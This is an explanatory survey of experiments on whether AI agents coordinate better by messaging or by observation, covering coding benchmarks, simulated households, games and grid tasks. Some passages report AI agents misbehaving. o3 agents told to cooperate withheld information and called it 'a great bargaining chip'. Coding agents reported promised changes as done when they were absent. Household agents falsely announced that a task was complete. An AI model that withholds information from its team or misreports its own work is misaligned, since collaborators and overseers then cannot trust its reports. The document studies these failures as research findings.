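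- min over i of (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₘ) for independent agents, since one agent has to complete every stage;
- (min over i of Xᵢ₁) + (min over i of Xᵢ₂) + … + (min over i of Xᵢₘ) for a team, since everyone can continue from the first solution to each stage.

For example, suppose A needs 1 hour for the first stage and 9 for the second, while B needs 8 and 2. Each would take 10 hours alone. If A passes on its solution to the first stage, B can finish the second in 2 more hours, for a total of 3. This assumes that sharing takes no time and that the agents keep searching in different ways, since extra agents add nothing if they all copy the same idea and continue identically.

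Two longer tasks gave similar results. In the first, agents wrote a program to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle, and were scored on the average share of the rectangle that the tiles filled. Within three hours, the best of 20 three-agent teams reached 0.945. The best of 60 agents working alone reached 0.883, and the previous record was 0.894. In the second, agents made the smallest program they could that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got it down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. Only one team run was done on this task, so the result doesn't show how reliably a team would reach that size.

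In the record packing run, one agent sent a message proposing to place each tile where it would touch as many others as possible. Its own program was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour, so the idea looked weak. A second agent rebuilt the method from the message without reading the first agent's code, made it faster, and eventually raised the score above 0.90. An agent that saw only the scores would have had little reason to try the idea.

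Team members also received general advice that could help an agent working alone, such as changing approach after three attempts without improvement. Some of the gain may come from that advice.

Independent agents did better than teams when they had little time or computation. In the digit task, the team trailed for about the first hour. In two of the ARC-AGI-3 games, Park and colleagues gave each of five team members a fifth of the usual number of moves, and the team did worse than one agent with the full number.

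Independent agents also did slightly better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Pairs that communicated solved 60.7% of the tasks, while at least one of two agents working separately succeeded on 62.4%. Park and colleagues suggest that communicating agents often couldn't tell which partial solutions were worth building on, because the official tests ran only after they had finished. The separate agents also had two chances to be right, while each communicating pair produced one joint answer. The difference may be due to chance, since there were so few trials.

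### When no agent has the whole picture

Some tasks split the information so that neither agent can finish alone. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same 6-by-6 maze and hid a different half of the squares from each. The agents couldn't see each other's maps and had to agree on every move by message. The score measured how much of the distance to the goal they covered.

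Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier. Nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when one agent had both half-maps. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could both solve the mazes alone, but pairs of o3 scored 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39.

One pair of Grok 3 agents had trouble because they read coordinates differently. The first used (1, 2) to mean row 1, column 2, and the second took it to mean column 1, row 2. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in both systems, so the mismatch wasn't apparent at first. The second agent then reported a wall where the first saw a path, and the first accepted the correction.

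A clear opening message prevented many such problems. In one example, o3 began by stating that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner, then listed every square it could see and asked about particular squares it couldn't. GPT-4.1 mini began by suggesting that the agents share what they saw around the start. When these two models worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the scores of pairs of weaker models, even though o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message and so couldn't have given them the answer.

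In *AsymPuzl*, one agent knew the position and shape of each piece and the other knew its shape and colour. On five-piece puzzles, pairs of GPT-5 and pairs of Claude 4.0 solved every one, usually in two turns, by sending everything they knew. GPT-4o solved 43% without feedback and tended to send one fact at a time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama model solved none and often ignored their partners' messages. Most models could solve the puzzle alone when they had all the information, so most of the failures came from communication.

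Agents can easily send everything when there are only five pieces, but in a larger task they have to decide what to mention and may leave out the facts that matter most. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks. Suppose four agents must choose between storerooms X and Y. All four know the same two advantages of X, and each knows a different advantage of Y. Each agent prefers X because it knows two advantages of X and one of Y, although together they know four advantages of Y and only two of X.

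A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that human groups talked much more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member had. These groups were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Anthropic ran a similar test with groups of four agents in 400 scenarios per model, such as hiring or buying property. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better of two options about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, less often than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Giving one agent all the information was therefore much more reliable than having several agents combine it by talking, at least when it all fit in one agent's input.

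### When agents don't share what they know

An agent may also understand what a teammate needs and still not send it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this with ten copies of a model over 20 rounds. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. A public directory listed who held each piece but not what it contained. Agents could send unlimited messages without penalty, and they kept a copy of anything they shared. They were told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

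A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out why the models completed fewer. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total.

| Model | Agents ask and answer | Software asks, agents answer | Agents ask, software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
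| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The agents built on o3 reached 95% when software answered requests on their behalf, so they could ask for information and finish tasks. They did badly when they had to answer requests themselves. In 39% of their private notes, they wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way.

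Yadav and colleagues put o3-mini in the same category, but the evidence is weaker. When its agents made their own requests, they answered 95% of those they received. Their output fell only when software sent requests to every holder of a missing piece in every round. The drop looks more like trouble handling so many requests than reluctance to help.

A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, and explicit instructions to ask, answer and submit raised it by 83%. o3 did worse than the less capable o3-mini, but across all eight models tested, capability had no clear relationship to performance.

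Observation has an advantage over messages here because it doesn't depend on a teammate's willingness to help. If the directory had shown what each piece contained, o3's reluctance to share that information wouldn't have mattered.

### Sent, read, believed and used

For a message to help, the sender must send it, and the recipient must read it in time, believe it and use it correctly. The chance that all four happen is

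q = P(sent) × P(read) × P(believed) × P(used),

where each probability assumes that the previous steps succeeded. This is the same q as in the earlier calculation of when a message pays. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, q is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, just short of the 0.83 that made a message worthwhile in the example with a 60% chance of a clash.

How much an agent should trust a message depends on who sent it. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. The agent wasn't warned that one scout sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In the hidden-profile test, agents had to take a lone dissenter seriously, so making them more trusting would help there but hurt in the scout test.

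Even a complete and accurate message can be hard to use. In one version of Chu and Shen's lookup task, a message contained all 1,024 entries of the manual in a compact code. The recipient found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when it could reason for up to eight times as long, or when it asked for the entry it needed.

The remedy depends on which step of communication fails. A bonus helped agents built on o3 because they weren't sending what they knew. It would have done nothing for Fable's agents, which posted reports that their teammates didn't read. Adding those reports to every prompt would have ensured delivery, but a report sent at the end of a job can't help a teammate that has already finished.

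## Does talking help agents that share a physical or simulated space?

Agents that share a building or a game world can usually still see something of one another when their messages are switched off. Experiments in such spaces therefore come closer than most to comparing observation alone with observation plus messages. But they differ widely in how much the agents could see, and most measure success without counting duplicated work.

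### Robots that left a visible mark

The 1994 experiments by Balch and Arkin, run mostly in simulation, are the classic comparison. Each robot could sense obstacles, other robots and objects of interest within a limited range. One task was foraging, as in the box example. In the consuming task, the robots worked on each object where they found it. In the grazing task, they had to cover a whole area, as if mowing a lawn.

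Balch and Arkin gave the robots one of three levels of communication. At the lowest level, robots relied only on their own sensors. At the next level, each robot signalled whether it was still searching or had found something, and searching robots headed towards one that had. At the highest level, a robot also sent the location of what it had found.

The simple signal sped up foraging and consuming, and adding the location brought little further benefit. In grazing, communication made almost no difference, because the robots could see which ground a teammate had already covered. Covered ground is a much clearer trace of a teammate's work than the bare shelves in the box example.

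### Household agents that paid for each message

An early study with language models also found little benefit from messages, for a different reason. In *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) built CoELA, a system in which two GPT-4 agents moved objects around simulated homes. Depending on the test, each agent received first-person images or a symbolic description of its surroundings, including its partner when in view. In one failed exchange, an agent saw its partner holding a container and an object and advised it to put the object in the container, which the partner was already doing.

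Sending a message took time the agent could have spent acting, so each agent drafted a message and then chose whether to send it or do something else. This was an early form of the methods in which an agent sends a message only when it is unsure enough to need one.

In a CoELA test on ten tasks, switching off messages did not significantly increase the number of steps two AI agents needed, while removing their memory nearly doubled it. The test could easily have missed a moderate effect, because it covered so few tasks and cost limited the main CoELA experiments to one run each. The step count also includes the steps spent sending messages, so a useful message that saves three steps but takes three to send leaves the total unchanged.

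In 80 trials with eight people, human-AI pairs did take more steps when the AI couldn't communicate. People also trusted a silent partner less, rating it 4.7 out of 7 compared with 6.3 for one that could talk. Zhang and colleagues measured completion time but not how often partners repeated each other's work.

### Newer models in a shared flat

More recent experiments show much larger losses when agents can't talk. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five agents on 96 tasks in a simulated flat. Each task, such as laying a table or filling a fridge, required the team to fetch and deliver two to seven objects.

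Before each action, an agent received images of the view ahead, behind, left and right, and was told how much of the task was complete. It also started with a list of places where each object might be. Teammates seem to have been visible when nearby, since one agent wrote that it could see a teammate holding milk although the task called for juice. Agents in the silent condition therefore had to coordinate by observation alone, but they couldn't see what was happening in other rooms.

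Each task came in two versions. In the parallel version, every agent could enter every room. In the sequential version, each agent had to stay in its own part of the flat, so the agents had to pass objects to each other, which they could do only within two metres.

In the standard condition, each agent could broadcast one message to the team before every action. Liu and colleagues removed these messages for four open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in full.

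| Model | Parallel: one agent | Parallel: two, silent | Parallel: two, messages | Sequential: two, silent | Sequential: two, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 71.9 | 83.3 | 17.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 58.3 | 58.3 | 80.2 | 7.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85.4 | 86.5 | 93.8 | 6.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 35.4 | 27.1 | 45.8 | 4.2 | 7.3 |

Every parallel column uses a total of 60 actions, so each member of a pair had 30. A pair that matches a single agent has done the job in half the time. But a silent partner often added little. With Qwen3-VL 32B, adding a silent second agent left the success rate unchanged, while adding one that could talk raised it by 22 percentage points. With Gemma, messages only offset the harm caused by adding a silent partner.

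Silence did far more harm in the sequential version for three of the four models. When both agents can go anywhere, either can deliver an object alone if the other makes a mistake. When they have separate rooms, one may have to bring a cup to a door just as the other comes to collect it, and neither can see the other until they meet. Without messages, the share of failed handovers rose from 32% to 49% for Gemma, from 29% to 73% for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 40% to 90% for Qwen3.5. The fourth model, Qwen3-VL 8B, attempted no handovers when silent and rarely succeeded even with messages.

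Silent agents also kept trying to enter rooms that were closed to them. For Gemma, the frequency of this error rose from 0.04 to 0.30. Many agents apparently hadn't settled on a plan with a handover, so bad timing was only part of the problem.

Liu and colleagues also varied team size on the parallel tasks and concluded that messages matter more in larger teams. Their figures support this for only one of the two models they tested.

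| Agents | Qwen3-VL 32B: messages | Silent | Difference | Qwen3-VL 8B: messages | Silent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.2 | 58.3 | 21.9 | 45.8 | 27.1 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 52.1 | 39.6 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 84.4 | 46.9 | 37.5 | 46.9 | 32.3 | 14.6 |

The benefit of messages grew with each extra agent for the larger model but was greatest with two agents for the smaller one. Teams shared a total of 60 actions, so each member of a four-agent team had only 15. The growing loss for silent teams may come partly from having fewer chances to recover after a clash.

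### How much of the loss was duplicated work?

Liu and colleagues are unusual in measuring clashes separately from success, as the share of actions in which agents got in each other's way, for example by grabbing or opening the same object. Silence raised this share for all four models, from 1.9% to 2.3% for Gemma, 2.0% to 2.8% for Qwen3-VL 32B, 0.8% to 3.6% for Qwen3.5 and 1.0% to 1.7% for Qwen3-VL 8B.

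These increases are too small to explain much of the fall in success. For Qwen3-VL 32B, the rise is about half an action in a run of 60, while the success rate fell by 22 points. The measure leaves out slower kinds of duplication, though, such as searching a cupboard that a teammate has already checked. Liu and colleagues list repeated labour and redundant exploration among the failures they saw, but they don't report how often these happened with and without messages, so the share of the loss that came from redundant work is unknown.

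Fewer conflicting actions also didn't guarantee more success. In one variant, agents discussed their plans in turn and could hold another round if they disagreed. For Gemma, this cut the share of conflicting actions from 1.9% to 0.1%, but the team completed 80.2% of the parallel tasks, compared with 83.3% when each agent broadcast one message.

Agents sometimes clashed even after announcing their plans. In one run, two agents each told the team they were taking the wine from the coffee table, and then both tried to grab it. Their messages revealed the conflict, but the agents had no rule for deciding who should give way. In teams of five Qwen3-VL 32B agents, such duplicate grabs occurred in 57.4% of runs.

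Messages can also spread mistakes. In 1% to 1.5% of runs, an agent wrongly announced that the task was complete, its teammates stopped working, and the team failed. In another case, an agent picked up a bowl but reported that it had the wine glass, so the others stopped looking for it.

### Keeping a shared record instead of broadcasting

Liu and colleagues also replaced broadcasts with a shared record that every agent read before acting and updated afterwards. It listed each agent's location, plan and held objects, task progress, and claims on particular objects. Liu and colleagues call this implicit communication, but by the definition used here, most of these entries are messages in a fixed format.

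With the Qwen3-VL models, the shared record used far fewer tokens than broadcasting and raised success on parallel tasks. Teams using the record completed more of the task in the first steps of a run, and they had fewer conflicts than teams that broadcast when the step limit was short. A current list of claims is presumably most useful at the start, when most objects still have to be handled and many agents could choose the same one.

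The record lowered success on sequential tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents need messages when timing and position have to match exactly. The order of events in their software fits this explanation, because broadcasting agents exchange messages just before they act, whereas the record contains only what teammates wrote on earlier turns. Information that is one turn old is nearly always good enough for dividing up eight cupboards, but it may not be for meeting at a door.

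### When agents have to act together

An agent may know exactly where its teammates are and still need a message to coordinate with them. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a survival game called ALEM, where teams of three agents gathered resources, made tools and fought monsters. Some jobs required two or three agents to act on the same target in the same turn. Others required one agent to start the job and another to finish it within a few turns.

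Each turn, an agent received a text description of the nearby terrain and the position and health of every teammate. If a joint job was visible, the text also gave the number of agents it required. Silent agents could therefore follow one another's movements but not see one another's plans. The game also has a fixed action for requesting a resource, so agents may still have communicated to some extent without free-text messages.

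Tessera and colleagues removed one component at a time on the hardest setting, with ten runs for Gemini and twenty for Gemma. They scored joint jobs and everything else separately, as percentages of the maximum possible reward.

| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro: joint jobs | Other jobs | Gemma 4 31B: joint jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
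| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Little or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Removing messages hurt joint jobs more than removing either of the other components, but had little consistent effect on other jobs. As in the Stag Hunt, agents that have to act at the same moment can't wait to see what the others do. An agent could infer from a teammate's position that the teammate is getting ready, but not which turn the teammate will choose. Removing messages should do less harm when a job allows a window of several turns, since an agent can see the first step and respond. Tessera and colleagues don't report results by type of job for the teams without messages, so this is untested.

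The content of the messages fits this explanation. Another language model labelled a sample of them, and by its labels Gemini proposed a joint target in 39% of its messages, assigned actions to teammates in 41% and coordinated timing in 36%, compared with 31%, 31% and 22% for Gemma. In one message, Gemini named a tree that needed three agents, gave each teammate a side to stand on and asked everyone to wait until the whole team was ready. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained a question.

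In the shared flat, too, runs in which an agent asked a teammate to do something specific, such as fetch an apple, succeeded 12 to 13 percentage points more often than runs without such a request. Runs in which agents asked about each other's state or whereabouts succeeded 10 to 16 points less often. Agents mostly asked these questions when they were already stuck or couldn't find something, so the lower success rate doesn't mean the questions did harm.

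Messages helped little if agents didn't know when they had to cooperate. In a separate test, Gemma agents could talk and were given the ordinary rules of ALEM. They scored 0.7% on joint jobs without the rules and on-screen cues for those jobs, and 8.8% with them. This information about the task helped Gemma at least as much as being able to send messages.

Tessera and colleagues report only reward, which doesn't show how much work the agents duplicated. Duplication could lower the score by wasting turns, since the team earns each reward only once, however many agents contribute.

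### What happens when agents see less

The experiments described so far keep each agent's view fixed and remove its messages. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) also varied the view in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*. Two small trained networks had to reach two different goals on a grid. In one condition, each agent could see both goals and its teammate, and in the other, it could see only what lay within three squares. Each agent could send a 0 or a 1 at each step and learned during training how to use this signal.

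After training, Hill and colleagues replaced every message with 0. On a 6-by-6 grid, success fell from 89.4% to 88.6% for agents that could see everything, and from 31.9% to 30.3% for agents with the limited view. These losses of 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points are about 1% and 5% of the original success rates. Theory predicts a larger loss for agents with a limited view, but both effects are small, and the researchers give no margins of error.

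Larger grids produced much more dramatic results. The agents could now see only two squares away and had 200 steps.

| Messages | 10-by-10 grid | 15-by-15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One learned symbol, 0 or 1 | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| A summary of the agent's planned moves | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The zeros in the first row show that the training method failed to find a good silent strategy, not that the task can't be done in silence. Two agents wandering at random on the smaller grid would land on both goals at once in about 3% of games, so agents that never succeed have learned something worse than wandering. A simple rule should work almost every time: each agent sweeps the grid and stops at the first goal without a teammate on it.

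The advantage of sending plans is also hard to separate from the effect of larger messages. A plan message had eight symbols with eight possible values each, allowing about 16.8 million different messages, while the simpler system had only two. Hill and colleagues tried giving the simpler system longer messages, but in most cases it learned almost nothing. They measured success and, on the small grid, completion time. They penalised agents during training for choosing the same goal but don't report how often this happened.

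### People needed messages less

Human teams can do well with a limited view and no talking. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in an apple-picking game. Each player saw only its own surroundings, which the software described in text for GPT-4. When talking was allowed, people sent short voice messages and the agents wrote messages of up to 50 words.

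This task was only partly cooperative. The researchers told each person to collect as many apples as possible, but a tree stopped producing for good once someone took its last apple. A programmed player harvested greedily throughout, and some apples disappeared at random. The researchers scored each group on how well it maintained the apples and trees and kept access to them fair and regular.

People scored highly in almost every scenario, and talking helped them only a little. GPT-4 agents did much worse as conditions became harsher, and messages helped them considerably, but not enough to match people. People probably did well without talking because they tended to leave the last apple on a tree. If everyone follows that rule, the group can protect its trees without discussing them, much as a convention can replace a message about which room to take.

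The comparison used GPT-4, an old model, which had to work from a description while people could look at the screen, so the gap may not hold for current systems. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also didn't measure duplicated effort. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the CoELA study, where people did worse with a silent partner. Those people were working with software and may not have been able to assume that it followed the same unspoken rules they did.

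### Do visibility, task order and team size explain the results?

The next table shows how far scores fall when agents can't send messages, as a percentage of the score with messages, so that readers can compare studies. Ranges show the spread across different models.

| Setting | What silent agents could see | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues, full view | Teammate and both goals | 1% |
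| Hill and colleagues, limited view | Anything within three squares | 5% |
| Liu and colleagues, parallel | Own surroundings and task progress | 8–41% |
| Liu and colleagues, sequential | The same, but agents kept to separate rooms | 42–90% |
| Tessera and colleagues, other jobs | Nearby terrain, teammates' position and health | From a 16% loss to a 14% gain |
| Tessera and colleagues, joint jobs | The same | 57–70% |

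Task order, meaning whether one agent's step has to wait for or coincide with another's, is the best-supported explanation of when talking helps. The sequential tasks in the shared flat don't prove this on their own, because keeping agents in separate rooms also limited how much they saw of each other. In ALEM, however, agents had the same information about their teammates on joint jobs as on other jobs. Without talking, they still lost most of their score on joint jobs, while their score on the others changed little. Dependence between agents' actions therefore seems to matter even when visibility doesn't change.

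Visibility probably matters too, but the direct evidence is a difference of less than one percentage point between trained networks. How much it matters also depends on what the agents can see. The grazing robots could get all the information they needed from a mown strip, but an ALEM agent couldn't work out when to strike from a teammate's exact position. A better test would run the parallel tasks in the shared flat with and without messages, and hide teammates from the images in half of the runs of each kind.

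The evidence on team size is the weakest. The benefit of messages grew with team size for one Qwen model but not for the other, and larger teams had fewer actions per agent. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) also found in *COOP²* that the effect depends on the model. Their agents gathered resources and made tools under a time limit that included time spent thinking and talking. The experiments varied which agents could talk to each other, but not what they could see.

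| Team | No messages | Leader coordinates | Agents discuss in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.4 agents | 809.0 | 266.8 | 181.6 |
| Six GPT-5.4 agents | 691.4 | 230.4 | 34.6 |
| Three GPT-5.4-mini agents | 146.8 | 39.4 | 29.4 |
| Six GPT-5.4-mini agents | 86.8 | 141.8 | 27.4 |

These scores are averages of five runs each and vary widely between runs. A leader helped the weaker model only in the larger team and hurt the stronger model in both team sizes, partly because talking left less time to act. The three GPT-5.4 agents completed about 100 steps in silence, 68 with a leader and 54 when they discussed in turn. Their score per step also fell, from 8.2 to 4.0 and 3.4 respectively, but a shorter game itself lowers the score per step because the most valuable resources become available late.

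The messages did make the GPT-5.4 agents less likely to lack the tools they needed when they tried to collect something. Yang and colleagues measured an average shortfall of 0.24 without messages, 0.11 with a leader and 0.07 with discussion. But the agents that exchanged messages ran out of time to make as many attempts.

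## Does talking prevent duplicated work in software projects?

Unlike agents in a shared flat, who can see each other when they meet, coding agents often can't see what their teammates are doing, because each works on its own branch of the project. Until the branches are merged, an agent can unknowingly write a function that its teammate has already finished, or change one that its teammate's code relies on, so messages ought to be especially useful here.

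### Two agents and two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this question with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task gives two agents the same version of a library and asks each to add a different feature. Neither agent sees the other's instructions. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines. They are also compatible, since the researchers wrote code for each version that contains all its features and passes every test. In 77.3% of the tasks, though, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflict, so an agent that ignores its partner risks writing code that conflicts with its partner's.

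Each agent could take up to 100 actions in an isolated workspace. The software added every message to the recipient's next prompt. At the end, it merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. A pair succeeded only if all the tests passed. Khatua and colleagues also tested pairs with no messaging tool, and single agents that built both features. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

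| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, silent | Two agents, messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Across the five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs with messages completed 558, or 46% fewer. The paper's abstract gives a loss of 30%, which doesn't match these counts. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents with effort to spare for coordination. On the hardest tasks, single agents rarely succeeded either, so there was little room for pairs to do worse.

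Messages made no significant difference to success for any model. This is surprising because agents could not see their partner's code whether or not they could exchange messages, so those without messages had no contact at all.

### Fewer conflicts but no more successes

The messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. A merge conflict occurs when both agents have changed the same block of lines and Git can't tell which version to keep. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. This probably didn't leave them too few actions for coding, because raising the limit of 100 actions brought no improvement.

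Fewer conflicts didn't lead to more successes partly because the evaluation software repaired many of the conflicts. If an ordinary Git merge didn't produce code that passed the tests, the software tried keeping both agents' lines wherever they clashed. If that failed too, it used a small language model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed after each stage.

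| Merge method | GPT-5, silent | GPT-5, messages | Claude, silent | Claude, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Git merge | 13.9 | 20.4 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Then keep both sides' lines | 26.7 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 24.9 |
| Then use the small model | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 25.9 |

With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs that could talk succeeded almost one and a half times as often as silent pairs. That advantage disappeared when the merge software could keep both agents' lines. The messages had mostly solved a problem that a simple merge rule could solve without using any of the agents' steps. In a project that rejects every conflicting change, the messages might have been worth sending. MiniMax-M2 pairs, however, did slightly worse with messages even under an ordinary merge.

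Merge conflicts are also a poor measure of redundant work, because either can occur without the other. Khatua and colleagues labeled duplicated work in failed runs, but their labels required evidence from the agents' conversation, so they can't be used to tell whether silent pairs duplicated more. The experiment therefore only partly answers whether talking prevents duplicated work.

In one of the labelled runs, even a clear warning did not prevent duplication. An agent that was adding a pattern to recognise GUIDs, a type of identifier, warned its partner that adding the same pattern would cause a conflict. The partner said it would add the complete section, including the first agent's pattern, and did so. The merged file kept the partner's version of the pattern, which was wrong, and the tests failed.

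The timing and content of messages seemed to matter more than their number. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent's first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Runs without conflicts also had about two plans for every question, while runs with conflicts had 1.3. Agents in the runs without conflicts mentioned specific line numbers more often (32.6 times against 22.5).

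These are correlations, and a model that plans early may also be more careful in other ways. Task difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result, since early planning was associated with significantly fewer conflicts in seven of eight difficulty bands. As in the shared flat, questions may be associated with failure because agents ask them when they are already in trouble.

### Where to edit and what to build

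Khatua and colleagues explain the remaining failures by distinguishing two kinds of agreement. Agents can agree on where each will edit, which prevents merge conflicts, or on what the code should do, which makes the merged program work. In the box example, A might fill the left side of the store and B the right. They stay out of each other's way, but if A sorts its boxes by size and B sorts by room, it will be hard to find a particular box.

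The paper's main example comes from Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. One of its functions sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add a case_sensitive option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The other had to add an option to list the groups in reverse order. Both options belong in the same few lines at the start of the function.

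The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They identified the shared region as lines 1161–1230 and agreed on who would edit first. The first agent correctly set its option to be off by default and mentioned that this matched Jinja's existing sort function. The second agent also added the first agent's option to its own copy to avoid a conflict, but reported that the default was on. Neither agent noticed the difference, and the task failed.

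According to Khatua and colleagues, one message giving the exact default and asking the partner to copy it would have been enough. But the first agent had sent part of this information, so the partner's failure to use it also contributed.

The instructions may have encouraged agents to focus on the location of their edits. The prompt told them to prevent merge conflicts, share their approach early "with specific line ranges", and divide each file into sections that didn't overlap, but not to agree on defaults, names or the order of operations. Khatua and colleagues had refined the prompt by adding instructions for failures they observed, and concluded that most of the remaining errors came from coordination problems rather than the prompt's wording. But we can't tell from the published prompt how the agents would have done if it had emphasised design as much as location.

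### Why pairs failed despite talking

To find out what went wrong, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent said where it would add a list of filters, and its partner wrote code as if the list wouldn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and reported that it was done, but the merged code didn't contain it |
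| Communication | 26% | An agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer |

These shares represent 21, 16 and 13 runs, so a larger sample could change their order. Still, a missing message wasn't the main problem in about three-quarters of the runs. In the expectation failures, the recipient didn't use information it had received, and in the commitment failures, the message was false.

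Khatua and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models' training may contribute to the expectation failures. Developers train models to check claims before relying on them, which is sensible when a user may be mistaken or dishonest. An agent that can't see its partner's branch can't check the partner's claims about it, so it may rely on the code it can see, which doesn't include the partner's changes.

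Successful pairs sometimes avoided these problems by making specific agreements, though such exchanges were rare. They confirmed who would do what instead of relying on one agent's announcement, or they assigned exact blocks of lines. Some agents offered their partner a choice between two complete plans, so that a one-word reply settled both agents' next steps.

### What could agents gain from seeing each other's code?

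Seeing the partner's branch would probably help most with broken commitments. An agent could open the file and see whether lines 100–104 contained the promised check. In the Jinja task, the second agent could have copied the correct default from the first agent's code.

It might help less with expectation failures, where agents already had the information they needed. It also couldn't replace a plan in the first message, because neither branch contains any changes at that point. And agents might not look, as often happened in the shared-store experiments by Abrahamsson and colleagues.

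Khatua and colleagues propose screen sharing to give agents more information. More simply, they suggest that an agent could paste a function's signature (the line that lists its inputs and defaults) into a message, and could test whether the two branches work together before declaring its work finished. Testing may be more reliable because a test fails if the options have incompatible defaults, so the agent doesn't have to notice the discrepancy itself.

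A single agent can see everything it has written, so GPT-5's solo score of 48.3% is a rough guide to how much a pair could gain from seeing more of each other's work. Measuring the gain directly would require two more conditions in which agents can read each other's branches, one with messages and one without.

### Larger teams building one program

Adding agents lowered the success rate. On 46 tasks from three of the task sets, it fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were much easier than average, as the two-agent rate shows.

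Success may have fallen partly because the team had more features to get right, if each new agent brought its own. If each feature had the same independent chance of working, a success rate of 68.6% for two features would imply a chance of about 83% for each. Three features would then all work 57% of the time, and four 47% of the time. The actual rates were 10 and 17 points lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder. Khatua and colleagues don't report results for this test without messages, so it doesn't show whether messages slowed the decline.

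The five models in *CooperBench* date from 2025, and some newer models coordinate differently. Anthropic tested several generations of models by having teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum for sending messages and a code repository where agents could see the work that teammates had submitted.

Anthropic measured the share of pull requests, meaning proposed changes to the shared code, that the team eventually merged. It also measured how much agents worked on the same files. For each file, the score is the proportion written by other agents. An agent's overall score is an average that gives more weight to files in which it wrote a larger share. If an agent wrote 80% of one file and 10% of another, the two files score 0.2 and 0.9, and the average is

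(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.28.

A score near zero means the agent worked almost entirely in files of its own.

In teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6, agents worked in the same files but merged few of their changes, especially as the teams grew. With 80 agents, the Sonnet team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus team opened 980, but both closed only a small number. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

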